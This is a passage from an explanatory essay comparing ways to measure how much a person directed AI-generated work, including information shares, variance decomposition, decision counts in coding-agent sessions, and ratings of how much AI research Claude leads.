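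The assessor must therefore decide whose plan it was before doing the calculation, and that decision can change the result fivefold. The paper's calculation can also give a result outside the theoretical limit, because it uses the model's probability for the text with no prompt rather than an average over every prompt someone might have written.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues took 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models produce new versions from different amounts of human material. For news, a model might receive a whole article of about 530 words to polish, a summary of about 78 words, a title of about nine or a subject of about four. The scores generally followed that order, as they should if the measure works.

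The researchers also showed three annotators 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which example in each pair had more human contribution. The majority answer matched the measure in 95.93% of pairs, but the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than ten percentage points, which made a match easier. The annotators' instructions also defined human contribution as the ratio of information from the human input to the total information in the output. The result is therefore good evidence that the calculation carries out this definition, but not much evidence that the definition captures human direction.

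Many chatbots don't reveal their probabilities, so an assessor may have to use a different model to score their output. Xie and colleagues used open models to score text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and others, and the scores still fell in the expected order. When they scored real ChatGPT conversations, requests to edit or rewrite a text generally scored higher than requests for help with creative writing, and their two examples scored 92.86% and 16.14%.

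The score also depends on factors unrelated to the person's effort. The human share fell when the researchers asked for longer texts from the same titles, and when they raised the temperature, which makes word choices more random. Both results follow from the definition, because the input explains less of the output. But a university couldn't fairly compare two students' scores if one had used a higher temperature.

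Xie and colleagues tried to inflate the score by telling the model to use rare words or to mimic human writing, but neither instruction had much effect. Pasting in more material would probably work better.

They also extended the method to texts whose prompts nobody has. They assume that a model which produced a text from some input would have found it fairly predictable given that input, with an average surprise per token below a cutoff. Any surprise above the cutoff must then have come from a person. If *s* is the text's average surprise per token and *c* is the cutoff, the minimum human share is

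1 − *c*/*s*.

For Llama-3, they set *c* at about 0.55, based on responses to prompts from real conversations. A text with an average surprise of 1.1 would therefore have a minimum human share of 50%. A text with an average of 0.5 would get −10%, which they interpret to mean that the text needs little or no human contribution.

This version matched the annotators in 92.87% of pairs and was good at separating human-written from AI-generated text. But it measures how predictable the text is, which is a familiar weakness of AI detectors in schools. Someone who writes a conventional thank-you letter without help could score close to zero. Xie and colleagues caution against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and note that selecting and editing AI output may matter for copyright.

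### Share of variation

An assessor can also rerun the system with the same instruction and with different ones. If the output depends heavily on the instruction, changing the instruction should change the output more than repeating it does. If chance mostly determines the output, repeated runs of one instruction should differ almost as much as runs of different instructions.

To compare the two, the assessor picks a feature of the output and gives it a number, *Y*. For the research report, *Y* might be 1 if it recommends closing a factory and 0 if it doesn't. Let *X* be the instruction, *m*(*X*) the average of *Y* over many runs of that instruction, and μ the average over all instructions. Then

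*Y* − μ = [*Y* − *m*(*X*)] + [*m*(*X*) − μ].

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance of *Y* on the left. On the right, the product of the two brackets averages out to zero, because the runs of any one instruction fall above and below their own average by equal amounts. What remains is the law of total variance:

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *X*]).

The first term on the right is the variation within repeated runs, and the second is the variation between instructions. The instruction's share is the second term divided by the total.

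Suppose the assessor runs the agent many times on each of four versions of the goal, and it recommends closing the factory in 80%, 40%, 20% and 20% of runs. The overall average is 40%. The variance between instructions is (0.4² + 0² + 0.2² + 0.2²) ÷ 4 = 0.06. A yes-or-no feature with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance within instructions is (0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 4 = 0.18. The instruction's share of the total variance is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18), or 25%.

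Measuring how much of the variation between images comes from the prompt would make the US Copyright Office's argument about repeated prompts testable. The Office showed only that the same prompt can produce different images. Calculating the prompt's share of the variation also requires measuring how much the images change when the prompt changes, which the Office didn't do. If Jason Allen released his prompts, an assessor could run twenty of them fifty times each in the same version of Midjourney, then record the number of figures, the colours of the dresses and the direction of the light in each image.

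If the number of figures varied as much among images from the same prompt as among images from all the prompts, the Office's comparison with rolling dice would be right for that feature. If the number changed mainly with Allen's wording, he would have evidence that he had directed it. He might have influenced the light but not the dresses, which would fit a claim to part of the picture. But measuring how much of the variation comes from the prompts can't settle where to draw the line between an idea and its expression.

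The assessor needs enough runs per prompt to avoid mistaking chance differences for the person's influence. With only three runs per prompt in the factory example, chance would add about 0.18 ÷ 3 = 0.06 to the variance between the averages, doubling it. Statisticians can subtract this amount, but the resulting estimate is less precise. The assessor also has to let the random seed vary, because with a fixed seed the instruction's share will be close to 100% however little the person specified.

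This measure's main failure is that the share of output variation attributed to the instruction depends on which instructions the assessor compares. If one instruction asks for a cat and another for an opera in space, nearly all the variation will come from the instruction, but almost none will if they differ only by a comma. A usable rule would have to specify which instructions to compare, such as the person's own successive prompts, and a different choice could give a very different share.

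A large share can also reflect influence without control. If "no cake" makes a cake more likely, the variance counts that effect in full.

Repeating the process takes little time and compute for a picture but a lot for an agent that works for hours, and it is impossible if the agent has already sent the emails. The measure also can't score a single finished report. The 25% describes how the agent responds to a particular set of goals, so two people who used the same goals would get the same score even if one of them never opened the result.

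### Share of decisions

Counting decisions comes closer to what people usually mean by directing. The assessor lists the choices that shaped the work, attributes each to the person or the AI system, and calculates the person's share. This requires a log of the whole conversation and the AI system's actions.

The largest published attempt to measure this is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. It classed each decision as planning (such as what to do or what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change or what code to write), and judged whether the user or Claude had made it. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the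 execution decisions.

Kim and colleagues found a similar division in their chatbot logs, though the models there did almost all of the execution. The exact percentages probably depend on the tasks and on what each team counted as a decision.

Anthropic compared its results with telemetry, the data that Claude Code records automatically. As expected, Claude took fewer actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions (about eight) than when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions (about 16). The telemetry also recorded code changes in over 90% of the sessions that a model had labelled as creating or changing code. But this second check concerns the type of work, and a record of changed lines doesn't show who decided to change them.

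The company also says that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on "the majority of sessions", which could mean anywhere from just over half to nearly all. It doubts that human labels could serve as the correct answer, because the sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. This is a serious problem for using such scores in disputes, because if a student or copyright applicant challenged a score, there would be no agreed correct answer to compare it with.

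Counting actions instead of decisions would be a poor way to measure how much a person directed the work. Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task, partly by how precisely they gave directions and what they asked it to verify. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, and expert sessions succeeded more often. Experts would seem to have directed less if measured by their share of the actions, even though they may have just given instructions that Claude could follow for longer.

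For the research report, suppose an assessor finds four planning decisions. The person set the goal and chose the plan, while the agent decided which sources to trust and what to leave out, so the person's planning share is 50%. If the assessor also finds 46 execution decisions and attributes four of them to the person's edits, the person's execution share is about 9%, and the combined share is 6 out of 50, or 12%.

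A second assessor might divide the agent's work more finely and count 196 execution decisions, with the person still making only four of them. The person's share of all decisions would fall to 3%, but their share of planning decisions would stay at 50%. Keeping the planning and execution shares separate is therefore an improvement, though assessors can disagree about planning decisions too. The count's main flaw remains, because it gives choosing the research question the same weight as choosing a source.

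### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic also uses its models to estimate how much of its research they do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, presents this as one of three measures that could help the public follow AI development. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

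Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from level 0 to level 5. (O\*NET is a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks.) At level 3, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At level 5, AI works autonomously with little or no human involvement.

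For example, if the job is to watch a training run for problems, a researcher at level 3 might tell Claude which measurements to examine and then decide what to do about a fault. At level 4, the researcher might ask Claude to keep the run healthy, and Claude would find the fault, work out a repair and present it for approval.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model then assigned a level. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

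The 26% is the share of work in which Claude reached level 4, not a share of decisions, so it doesn't show that people made the other 74% of the decisions or that they made none in the work Claude led. The threshold can also exaggerate a gradual change. A task just below level 4 in February was left out of the share, but if Claude did slightly more of it by August, the whole task was included.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the move to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch AI's definition is narrower for most tasks, because a person still makes the high-level request. But its list includes some tasks that are choices of direction, such as whether to scale up a training method. We would learn much more about human direction from Claude leading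 one of those than from Claude leading the repair of a training run, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". A separate Claude model acts as the judge, so the rating doesn't come from the conversation being rated, but two related models may misread the same evidence in the same way. The level also depends on how much a person supervised, which work records may not show. If a researcher approved a result without reading it, Claude might choose level 4 because of the approval when level 5 would be more accurate.

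Outsiders have had limited ways to check such claims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the related question of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like the 26%. For now, as with the grades at Agents4Science, the people who report the number also control most of the evidence.

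### A one-word order and an unread brief

Two invented cases test the measures harder than the research report does. In the first, an agent prepares to replace a company's live customer database and asks for permission. An employee types "yes", and the agent replaces the database and writes a 1,000-word account of what it did. In the second, a manager receives a 3,000-word brief from a consultant, pastes it into a chatbot unread and asks for a report based on it. The chatbot follows the brief closely, and the manager submits the chatbot's report without reading it.

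| Measure | Research report | One-word order | Unread brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Information | 4% or 20% | Under 0.1% | 70% |
| Variation | 25% | 100% | High |
| Decisions | 50% of planning, 9% of execution | 2% overall | 90% of planning |

The employee's "yes" adds no words to the account. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the answer carries 1 bit of information, compared with 1,500 for the account. If the employee approves 99% of requests, a "yes" carries about 0.014 bits and a "no" carries 6.6. These figures measure how unexpected the answer was, but the customers whose records are at stake care about what it caused.

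If an employee's only decision was to give an approval and the agent made 49 other decisions, the employee made 2% of the total. An assessor could give the approval more weight because it mattered more, but would then need a rule for weighing consequences, and different assessors would probably choose different weights.

The share of variation best captures the consequence of the employee's answer. If the agent always replaces the database after "yes" and never after "no", the answer accounts for 100% of the variation in whether the database is replaced. It could account for close to none of the variation in how the agent carries out the replacement. The assessor therefore has to choose the right feature to measure in advance, which is easy for a database and harder for a report with hundreds of claims. The share would also be 100% if the employee typed "yes" by reflex.

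The unread brief produces the opposite error. Suppose the chatbot's report contains 9,000 bits of information on its own but only 2,700 given the brief, so the input accounts for 70%. The share of variation would also be high, because different briefs would produce different reports. If the brief settled nine of the ten planning decisions, a model given only the conversation would probably attribute all nine to the manager, because they appear in the manager's message, even though the consultant made them.

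The manager scores 0% when direction is measured by share of words. That score is correct, but only by accident, because a manager who had spent a month writing the same brief would also score 0% despite having directed most of the report.

These measures are flawed partly because they treat everything in a person's message as that person's contribution. An assessor could correct this by tracing the source of each part of the input and crediting the manager only with the choice to use the brief. That would require records from outside the conversation, such as the consultant's email, which a manager who wanted a high score would have no reason to supply. Even with the email, the assessor would know only who wrote the brief, not whether the manager had studied it and agreed with it before pasting it in.
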